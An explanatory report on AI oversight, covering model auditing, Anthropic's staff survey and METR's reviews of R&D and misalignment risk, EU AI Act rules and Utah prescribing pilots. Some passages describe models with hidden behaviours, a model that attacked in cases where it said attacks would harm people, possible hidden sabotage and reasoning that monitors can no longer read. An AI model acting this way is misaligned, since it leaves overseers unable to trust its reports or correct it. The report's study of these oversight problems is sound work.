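Partial knowledge of this kind may also become more necessary. Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but they can learn less from it as models become able to do more without writing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing any reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

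### Trust through questioning

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician who works on genomics, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that people can build practical trust in a model without examining its internals. Nobody can inspect a colleague's brain, yet people trust one another well enough to run complicated societies. They ask for reasons, pose hypothetical questions and notice when an answer contradicts an earlier one. Chater and Myers propose that people question AI models in the same structured way for as long as they use them.

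One objection is that a model's explanation of its answer may have nothing to do with what produced the answer. Chater and Myers reply that this is often true of people too. Psychologists have found that people readily make up plausible reasons for choices whose real causes they cannot observe. Conversation still works because listeners probe these reasons and check whether they stay consistent over time.

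This is a good answer to anyone who would trust a model only if it could accurately report its own workings, but it is less reassuring about hidden aims. People can guess a good deal about a stranger's motives because they share the same biology and much of the same experience. Chater and Myers accept that people can't rely on this similarity with AI. They also accept that a capable system could pass every check and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive its questioners, and that studying internal mechanisms remains very important for safety.

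The AuditBench results give their proposal some support. Asking the models about their hidden behaviours rarely revealed them, but varied prompting exposed more than half. An auditor can also question a model in ways that are impossible with a colleague, such as writing the first half of its answer, or asking it the same question a hundred times when it has no memory of the earlier attempts.

The AISI investigation shows that questioning a model has to include checking its answers against its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers were sensible and could have been consistent from one day to the next, but they were a poor guide to what it did.

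Someone questioning a model therefore has to compare its answers with its actions. A hospital could ask a model whether it would include a drug dose in a patient's letter if the notes did not confirm the dose. It could then have the model write 100 such letters, made to look like ordinary work and mixed in with real ones that staff check before posting. If the model says it would leave the dose out but includes it in 15 of the letters, the hospital has learned how far to rely on the model's answers about such letters.

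## Anthropic's staff survey as evidence of safety

An AI company's employees often use a new model for weeks before anyone outside the company can. In February 2026, Anthropic used this experience as evidence about safety. To judge whether its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could. In May, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, in which it agreed that the danger was very low but found that the survey was weak evidence for this.

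### Tests the model had outgrown

Anthropic worries that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress until nobody can assess the risks in time. Its safety policy therefore set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have to explain how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing harmful goals.

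To rule this out for earlier models, Anthropic had used tests that any such model ought to pass. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that these tests were now of little use. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, the model has to speed up machine-learning code. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster.

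The model still failed a few tests. For example, its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed only 66% of the harder checks, below the 90% threshold. But most of the tests no longer helped determine whether the model could do a researcher's job. Passing them removes a reason to think that a model can't do the job, but doesn't show that it can, because the job includes weeks of loosely defined work.

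### Five people who first said yes

Sixteen Anthropic staff answered a survey question about whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that organises its work). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with a person's help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) then gave the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4 ..."

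This was not quite right. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but someone who misunderstood the question didn't answer no. Fifteen people put the chance below 50%, and one gave no usable answer.

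METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. The February text did not include the word "modest".

### Why "below 50%" is not "very low"

The lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If pᵢ is the probability that person i had in mind, this answer establishes only that

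0 ≤ pᵢ < 0.5

so the average of all the answers could be anything from zero to just under one half. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 49% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was one in a million.

Agreement among the 16 staff does not make the chance much smaller, because they were all judging the same model. Multiplying one half by itself 16 times gives 1 in 65,536, but that is the chance of 16 coins all landing heads. If 16 forecasters each put the chance of rain tomorrow at 40%, their combined forecast is still about 40%.

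Agreement does count for something if people make their mistakes independently. It counts for much less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that, before the survey, there was a 10% chance that better scaffolding could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher. Suppose also that everyone would say "unlikely" if it couldn't, and that if it could, there was still a 30% chance that they would all say "unlikely" because none of them had tried the right scaffolding. After 16 such answers, the chance that the model had the ability would be

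(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Asking 1,600 people with the same blind spot would give the same figure.

The numbers are invented, but such a blind spot was possible. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental scaffolding, but at most 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffolding. Someone who had used only the standard scaffolding would not have seen what the model could do with the experimental one. The survey also asked about improvements that nobody had made yet, so even very experienced users had to guess how far their experience would apply.

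The chance of catastrophe is lower than the 3% chance that a model could replace a junior researcher, because a great deal more would have to go wrong. But Anthropic based its "very low" rating on the model's limited abilities, so the strength of its argument depended on the evidence for those limits.

### Wording, follow-up and calibration

METR rated each problem by how much it weakened the argument. A significant issue added real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion.

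| Problem with the survey | Severity | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | Offer "below 1%", or let people give any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Also track measures such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research |
| The summary counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Report it separately |
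| The wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Only people whose answers implied more risk got a follow-up | Minor | None given |
| There were only 16 answers | Minor | Ask more people, and describe how long they had used the model and what access they had |

The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the level of safeguards Anthropic hoped to show it didn't yet need. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for, but thought the wording might lead them to understate what the model could do.

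METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

A one-sided follow-up can distort a result even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose four people misread the question, and two answered "likely" and two "unlikely". Contacting only those who said "likely" corrects their mistakes but leaves the other two mistakes in the count. A fairer rule would be to contact everyone whose answers seemed inconsistent, including anyone who said "unlikely" but reported a huge gain from using the model. The largest reported productivity gain was 700%, or eight times as much work done. Anthropic did not report how that person answered the question about replacement.

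METR doubted that the staff's judgments were well calibrated, citing its own trial in which software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The trial is a reason to distrust the survey, but not to think that it understated the danger, because if Anthropic's staff also overestimated what AI did for them, Opus 4.6 was less capable than they thought. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

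Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so it chose 16 respondents who included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. But it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to form an informed opinion of it. With so few respondents, comparing heavy and light users would have shown little.

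### What a correct answer would have missed

The staff could also have answered their own question correctly and still left the larger one open. METR pointed out that AI might greatly accelerate research without fully automating it. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, so no researcher would have been completely replaced.

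A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. If AI reduces the time for a share f of the work to zero, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work would double the pace, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time and computers are scarce. Research could still have been moving much faster already, even if all 16 people were right that the model could not replace a colleague.

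Anthropic's conclusion covered research in every field, including weapons development, although the survey concerned only AI research. The company treated AI research as an early warning for the other fields. METR thought this was probably correct, but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI's progress in different fields.

### Why METR agreed anyway

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated research in a dangerous field.

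This absence of reports is better evidence that the model can't do a researcher's job than it would be that the model isn't engaged in hidden sabotage. Many customers would have liked such a capable model, and some would surely have announced it if they had found one. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model in early February, because customers had to use the released model first.

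Anthropic was candid about its uncertainty. In the system card, it described the case as more tenuous than for any earlier model, placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone", and said there was a high probability that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, and already applied the required level of security. A mistaken survey would therefore have changed little about how the company released the model.

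The February *Risk Report* relied on the same 16 people for a stronger claim, that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The survey had been a reasonable way to judge whether a model was probably below a threshold when the company was taking precautions anyway, but it was not enough to support this claim.

### Turning experience into checkable evidence

Staff who work with a model every day are well placed to notice what it gets wrong. Those surveyed said that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, lost track of large codebases, and missed consequences of its changes that automated tests didn't cover. Anthropic also found that the model failed some real research tasks that would have been straightforward for entry-level staff.

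Such failures matter to the threshold because a replacement has to do the whole job, and a model hasn't replaced someone who has to keep repairing its plans. METR reported that examples of mistakes, along with other private information about how staff used the model, gave it meaningful further evidence that the risk was low.

How much a failure counts as evidence depends on what staff record about it. An outsider can do little with the survey comment that a model "lacks taste", but much more with the original instructions, the scaffolding, the model's work and a note of where it went wrong. She could then run the task ten times with different scaffolding. If the model succeeds, the original failure shows only that the first setup was poor. The examples should also come from a set fixed in advance, such as every task a team gave the model in one week. Otherwise a company that wanted reassurance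 could pick out only the failures.

Numerical forecasts would let others check people's judgement as well as the model's work. Before a new model's tools improve, each employee could give the probability that it will complete each of 20 specified tasks by a certain date. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is

score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an employee gives every task a 10% chance and the model completes eight of the 20. Her score is 0.33, worse than if she had said 50% each time, and Anthropic would have a reason to discount her next confident "unlikely".

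With this method, twenty forecasts can reveal gross overconfidence, but they can't show whether someone's "1%" should have been 3%, a difference that matters for catastrophic risks. Detecting it would take hundreds of forecasts about comparable events, and nobody has hundreds of comparable models to forecast.

Publishing how long each person had used the model, and for what, would also help. If the five who first disagreed had spent 200 hours giving Opus 4.6 long research projects, while the other eleven had mostly asked it short questions, the five's disagreement should worry readers more. If the reverse were true, the majority's answer would be more convincing. The February report did not give these details, though Anthropic mentioned that some respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.

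### Later models and withheld evidence

In July 2026 Anthropic adopted a threshold based on the overall pace of progress rather than on whether a model could replace a particular employee. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This largely meets METR's objection about partial automation, because it counts any speedup from AI, even if people still do some of the work.

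Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to mid-July. In the public version, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of Anthropic's indicators.

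In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, that its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals, from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed the claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or the training meant to give models good aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

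So the reassurance again depended mostly on what the models could not do, and it will weaken as they improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic also cannot always rely on the kind of public use that helped settle the question about Opus 4.6, because the August report covered an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release.

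Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Examples in that version, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report could not revise their view in this way. In the spring, by contrast, examples had reassured METR. Anthropic could have vetoed both the May and October reviews, but METR reports that nothing was removed from either.

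METR had much greater access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the new threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well to either side of two, so it can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks it has. Anthropic said in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

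The estimate also casts doubt on a second piece of evidence from February, when Anthropic reported, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady for about a year. If METR is right, the pace had begun to change a few months before that report, perhaps too recently for anyone to see it clearly.

This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so outside readers have to trust METR's interpretation, much as METR had to trust summaries of the conversations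 with the five employees.

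## Whether AI overseers should have to give reasons others can check

The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign competent people to oversee them. These overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to override or stop it. The Act does not require them to write down why they let it continue.

Written reasons would help anyone who has to rely on an overseer's judgement. People who read the results of Anthropic's staff survey, for example, learned what 16 employees answered but little about why. But people often explain their own judgements wrongly, and some well-founded warnings come from people who can't explain them at all. Requiring checkable reasons to approve a system, but not to pause it, would probably handle these problems best.

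### What the AI Act requires

High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. (A program that only drafts letters to patients may well fall outside the category.) Under Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, the supplier must provide such a system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
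- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, or decide not to use it;
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions.

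Familiarity with a system's behaviour is probably enough to learn its capacities and limitations, and Article 14 doesn't mention its mechanism. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, expects more. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) says that people have to understand how a system works to monitor it, and that the system's design should allow them to interpret its reasoning. Nobody can currently do this in full for a large language model, so a strict reading would rule out every possible overseer of one.

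The Act also requires records, but mostly of what the system did. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Users must keep these logs for at least six months.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The log must show who they were and how long each use of the system lasted, but it need not show what convinced them. An investigator could therefore learn that two officials had confirmed a false match within a minute, but not whether they had compared the faces or just trusted the system.

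The AI Act requires suppliers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still approve whatever appears on the screen if she has 300 cases to finish in a morning.

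### Later dates and voluntary guidance

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

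By October 2026 only one of the relevant standards, on quality management, had appeared. The standard on logging and human oversight was still unfinished. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, explain that they cover only which systems count as high-risk. Guidance on how to comply is to follow, but it may be difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests don't easily cover human oversight.

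Some voluntary guidance comes closer to requiring reasons. AESIA recommends recording both the action a system proposed and the action the human took. These records would show every disagreement, but not the reasons for it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), whose items include evidence that every decision can be traced to its grounds and justification. The checklist also recommends that institutions record and analyse every override. But institutions use it to assess themselves, and it is not a formal test of compliance. It also doesn't specify whether a decision's grounds have to include the overseer's own reasons for accepting what the system produced.

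IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* suggests that organisations preparing for the Act have evidence that somebody is really in charge, including the reviewer's name, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence would show that an organisation had a working procedure for oversight, but it could leave open whether the reviewer's judgement was good.

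### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah relies more on accumulated cases. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. As Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

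The state has limited its commitment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and says it is not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring the AI and cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability for physical harm.

An earlier Utah pilot, which lets the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions by AI, follows a similar pattern. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) called the approach a flawed way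 to regulate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended the pilot as a controlled test with a safety plan that officials and medical specialists had vetted.

Reviewing cases in stages is a sensible way to find common mistakes, but it can miss rare ones. If Nolla's AI chose the wrong cream for one patient in 20, the doctors would almost certainly notice within the first 100. If it made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 patients, the chance of no such mistake would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, among the first 100 patients and about 61% among the first 500. Review would probably have loosened before anyone saw the problem.

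Acne creams are a fairly safe place to take that chance, since few of their side effects are serious and a patient can usually stop using them. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for insulin. Utah's approach is therefore reasonable partly because the AI can prescribe only from a short list, a restriction the case count doesn't measure. A doctor could give that restriction as a reason for loosening review, and another doctor could check it.

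### The argument for inspectable reasons

The argument for inspectable reasons, meaning stated grounds for a judgement that another person can check against evidence, has three premises:

1. The most serious failures are too rare for an overseer's track record to show that she would prevent them.
2. Other people cannot correct or learn from grounds that she never states.
3. People affected by a decision need to know its grounds in order to contest it.

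An overseer who approves a system should therefore have to give reasons that others can check. The premises for this conclusion come from people with different concerns, some of whom were not writing about AI.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the point about rare failures in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were concerned with software for uses such as flying airliners, where even one failure in many millions of hours may be too many. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then

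probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. The same calculation applies to an overseer that has never approved a disaster. People who start with good evidence that failures are rare can be more confident, but they have to say what that evidence is.

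An organisation can partly make up for the shortage of failures by creating some. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode for tests, in which an insulin system might propose a dangerous dose to test whether the doctor catches it. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly and measuring how quickly and accurately people respond. An overseer who caught 19 of 20 varied errors would have a far more informative record than one who had never met any. But these tests, like NuScale's simulated accidents, include only errors that somebody thought of.

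The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues for putting intuitions into an external form, and his argument supports the premise about correction. Neonatal nurses could teach others the signs they used to recognise infection only after interviewers had helped them name those signs. The EDPS makes a similar assumption when it advises institutions to investigate the root causes of failures and include the lessons in training.

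The European consumer organisation BEUC holds the third premise. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they have no idea why an algorithm made them. BEUC campaigned for what became Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly harms them. The organisation must explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

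The right to an explanation is less useful if nobody recorded the reasons for the decision. Suppose a recruiter follows an AI's ranking and rejects a candidate, who asks for an explanation two months later. The recruiter may not remember the case and have to work out what the reason probably was. If the recruiter had written a sentence explaining the decision at the time, the candidate would have something more definite to dispute.

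The premises are good grounds for recording reasons, but they don't show that people who can give reasons judge better. The operator at Three Mile Island who cut the emergency water supply could say exactly why he did it, but he was wrong. A stated reason is useful when somebody competent checks it, preferably in time to act. Nuclear plants employ shift technical advisors partly to make such checks.

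### Police officers and their hunches

For more than half a century, American law has required police officers, even experienced ones, to justify their suspicions. In October 1963, Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had patrolled the city centre for about 30 years, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say later exactly what had first drawn his attention to them, but he could describe what they did next. They took turns walking past the same shop, looking in the window and then talking to each other, about a dozen times in all. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery, so he searched them and a third man, and found guns on two of the three.

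In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer's search was lawful. It accepted that an officer may draw conclusions from his experience that other people would not, but he must be able to support them with "specific and articulable facts" and not just a hunch.

The ruling doesn't require an officer to know how his own mind works. McFadden may have noticed the men because of tacit knowledge, but he justified the search by describing what he had watched them do, and a judge could consider whether that was suspicious. An AI overseer could work the same way. She might begin with a vague feeling that a model's answers had changed, then look for differences she could show to someone else.

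Police in New York City had to meet such a requirement hundreds of thousands of times a year. They recorded each stop on a form with boxes for common reasons, such as "furtive movements" or an area with a high crime rate. By 2011 officers were ticking "furtive movements" for about half of all stops. *Following the Script* (2015), a study of 4.5 million stops by Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller, found that officers' reasons fell into recurring patterns that became more settled over the years, as if officers had learned what to write.

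In August 2013 a federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, ruled that the city's use of these stops was unconstitutional. She noted that 88% of stops had led to neither an arrest nor a summons. The share of forms on which officers failed to name a specific suspected crime had risen from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Officers still gave reasons in the sense that they filled in the form, but a tick beside "furtive movements" gave a supervisor almost nothing to check.

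The police department had tried a stricter rule that March, ordering officers to describe the circumstances of each stop in their own words and give a copy to their supervisors. The political scientist Jonathan Mummolo studied the effect in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), using police records and interviews with officers. The share of stops that found evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately.

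Officers also made far fewer stops, about 192,000 in 2013 compared with about 533,000 in 2012. The order can't explain the whole drop, because the quarterly number had already fallen by more than half during 2012. Mummolo compared stops just before the order with stops just after it, so a gradual trend is unlikely to explain the sudden jump in the share that found evidence. The trial that led to Scheindlin's ruling also began in March 2013, and its effect is harder to separate from the order's.

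The share of stops that succeed can rise even when officers find less evidence. Suppose 1,000 stops had turned up 30 weapons before the order, and 400 stops had turned up 24 after it. The share would have doubled from 3% to 6%, and officers would have stopped 600 fewer people, but they would also have found six fewer weapons. Requiring reasons can make people drop a few good suspicions along with their weakest ones.

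The officers Mummolo interviewed said they became more cautious because they took the order as a sign of closer scrutiny from their managers. Writing down their reasons may have mattered less than expecting a supervisor to read them. An AI company that asks its reviewers for a paragraph but never reads it shouldn't expect the same result.

Who reads an overseer's reasons also matters. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychology experiments on how people think when they have to justify themselves. People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose views they did not know. When they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to say it. A reviewer at an AI company usually knows that her managers would like to release the model, so someone with no stake in the release would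 be a better reader.

### Reasons that people invent

A critic might say that requiring reasons just encourages people to make them up. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

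In a later experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive (*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, 2005). Sometimes the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

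These results are a serious problem for anyone who relies on an overseer's statement to learn what caused her decision, but a less serious one for someone who wants to know whether the decision was right. If a shopper says she chose the right-hand stockings for their finer knit, anyone can compare the knit and find no difference. This comparison shows that her reason was false, even though she was sincere and never realised that the stockings' position had influenced her.

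A reason that is true but didn't influence the decision is harder to deal with. A reviewer might approve a model because its answers sound confident, then write that it made only two errors in 500 tests. If that error rate is low enough, the approval is justified, whatever her motive. But she will still favour confident answers when the next model sounds just as confident and makes 30 errors. If she cites the error rate only when it supports approval, a reader who sees one report at a time may never notice.

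An organisation can test for this without relying on reviewers' introspection, by changing one thing at a time, as users do when they test language models. It could show all the reviewers the same answers, but rewrite them in a more hesitant style for half the reviewers. If reviewers approve the confident version much more often, style is influencing them, even if they all say they judged only accuracy.

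### Warnings that sound weak

A requirement to give reasons could also silence people who are right. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued that it was too cold to fly because they feared the boosters' rubber seals would not work properly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he was asked to quantify his concerns and said he couldn't. Managers overruled the engineers. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

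Boisjoly had reasons that others could check. He had seen soot that had leaked past the seals on an earlier cold-weather flight, and he knew that cold rubber springs back into shape slowly, but he had no numbers to support his warning. Organisations can therefore silence a good warning by accepting only one kind of reason, as well as by demanding reasons from someone who has none. Boisjoly also said that the engineers had been made to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that it was safe.

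Explaining a judgement may sometimes make it worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams. Students who simply tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with trained experts (a correlation of 0.55), but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts at all (0.11). The second group may have concentrated on whatever was easiest to describe. The effect might be smaller for overseers, because an error such as a wrong drug dose is not a matter of taste in the way jam is. An overseer can easily guard against it anyway by recording her verdict and how sure she is before she writes her reasons, so that a later reader sees both the first verdict and the reasons.

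The requirement may also favour people who speak and write well. In *Why Don't We Believe Non-native Speakers?* (2010), Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar found that listeners judged trivial statements less likely to be true when spoken in a foreign accent, even though the speakers were only reading out what the experimenters had written. Some later studies did not find this effect, but a polished report very likely does sometimes get more credit than a clumsy one with the same content. A nurse with 20 years' experience might lose an argument about a patient-monitoring program to a more articulate consultant who had only just started using it.

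Any reviewer can now have a language model turn a weak reason into three persuasive paragraphs. This helps people who write badly, but it makes good prose an even less reliable sign of good judgement. Readers would do better to ignore the quality of the writing and check the facts in it, which is easier if the form requires little else.

### Observations and predictions

Many of these problems come from asking people why they believe something. An organisation could instead ask them what they saw and what they expect to happen. The table shows how an overseer who feels uneasy about a hospital's letter-writing model might answer four such questions.

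| Question | An answer that is hard to check | An answer that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| What did you see? | The letters feel cold | Four of the last 30 letters gave bad news in the opening line |
| What do you expect? | This will upset people | At least five of the next 50 letters with test results will do the same |
| How sure are you? | Fairly sure | 70% |
| What would change your mind? | An improvement | No more than one such letter in the next 50 |

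A colleague can now read the next 50 letters. If six of them open with bad news, the overseer was right about the model, even if neither of them knows what in the model causes this or what first made her uneasy. If none do, she has learned something about her own judgement. Either way, her familiarity has led to a claim that doesn't depend on her memory or eloquence.

An overseer who can't describe what is wrong with a batch of letters may still be able to predict which of 40 new ones patients will complain about. If she does much better than chance, the hospital can look for what the letters she picked have in common, as interviewers did with the nurses' cases.

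Some failures are too dangerous to wait for. Nobody should test a suspicion about fatal doses by sending the next 50 letters. The overseer may be able to predict a less dangerous sign of the same fault, such as doses in the wrong units in drafts that a pharmacist checks before they are posted. If she can't think of one, the organisation has to decide on weaker evidence.

Answering these questions also takes time. An overseer who reviewed 200 outputs a day and spent three minutes explaining each decision would need ten hours for the explanations alone. She would soon fall back on a few stock phrases, as the officers in New York did. It seems better to require full answers when someone approves a system for a new use, relaxes a safeguard or overrides the system on an important matter, and to examine only a sample of routine decisions. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example.

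### Letting an unexplained concern stop a system

A police officer needs reasons to stop someone in the street but not to let them walk on, because the law puts the burden of justification on the action that intrudes on people. In AI oversight, the same principle would usually require reasons from whoever wants to expose people to a system, and less from whoever wants to hold it back. An overseer could then pause a system over a concern she can't explain, but she would have to explain her confidence in a system to approve it.

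The costs of mistakes support treating the two differently. Let p be the probability that there really is a problem, d the chance that an investigation during the pause would find it, H the harm that this would prevent and C the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile if

p × d × H > C

Suppose an overseer's unexplained concerns about the letter-writing model are right only one time in 20, and an investigation would find a real problem 40% of the time. If a bad batch of letters would do £300,000 worth of harm, pausing the model to investigate would prevent £6,000 of harm on average. Having staff write the letters themselves for a day might cost £1,500. The hospital should therefore pause the model, even though the overseer is probably wrong. Hospitals already reason this way when they let nurses call an emergency team just because they are worried about a patient.

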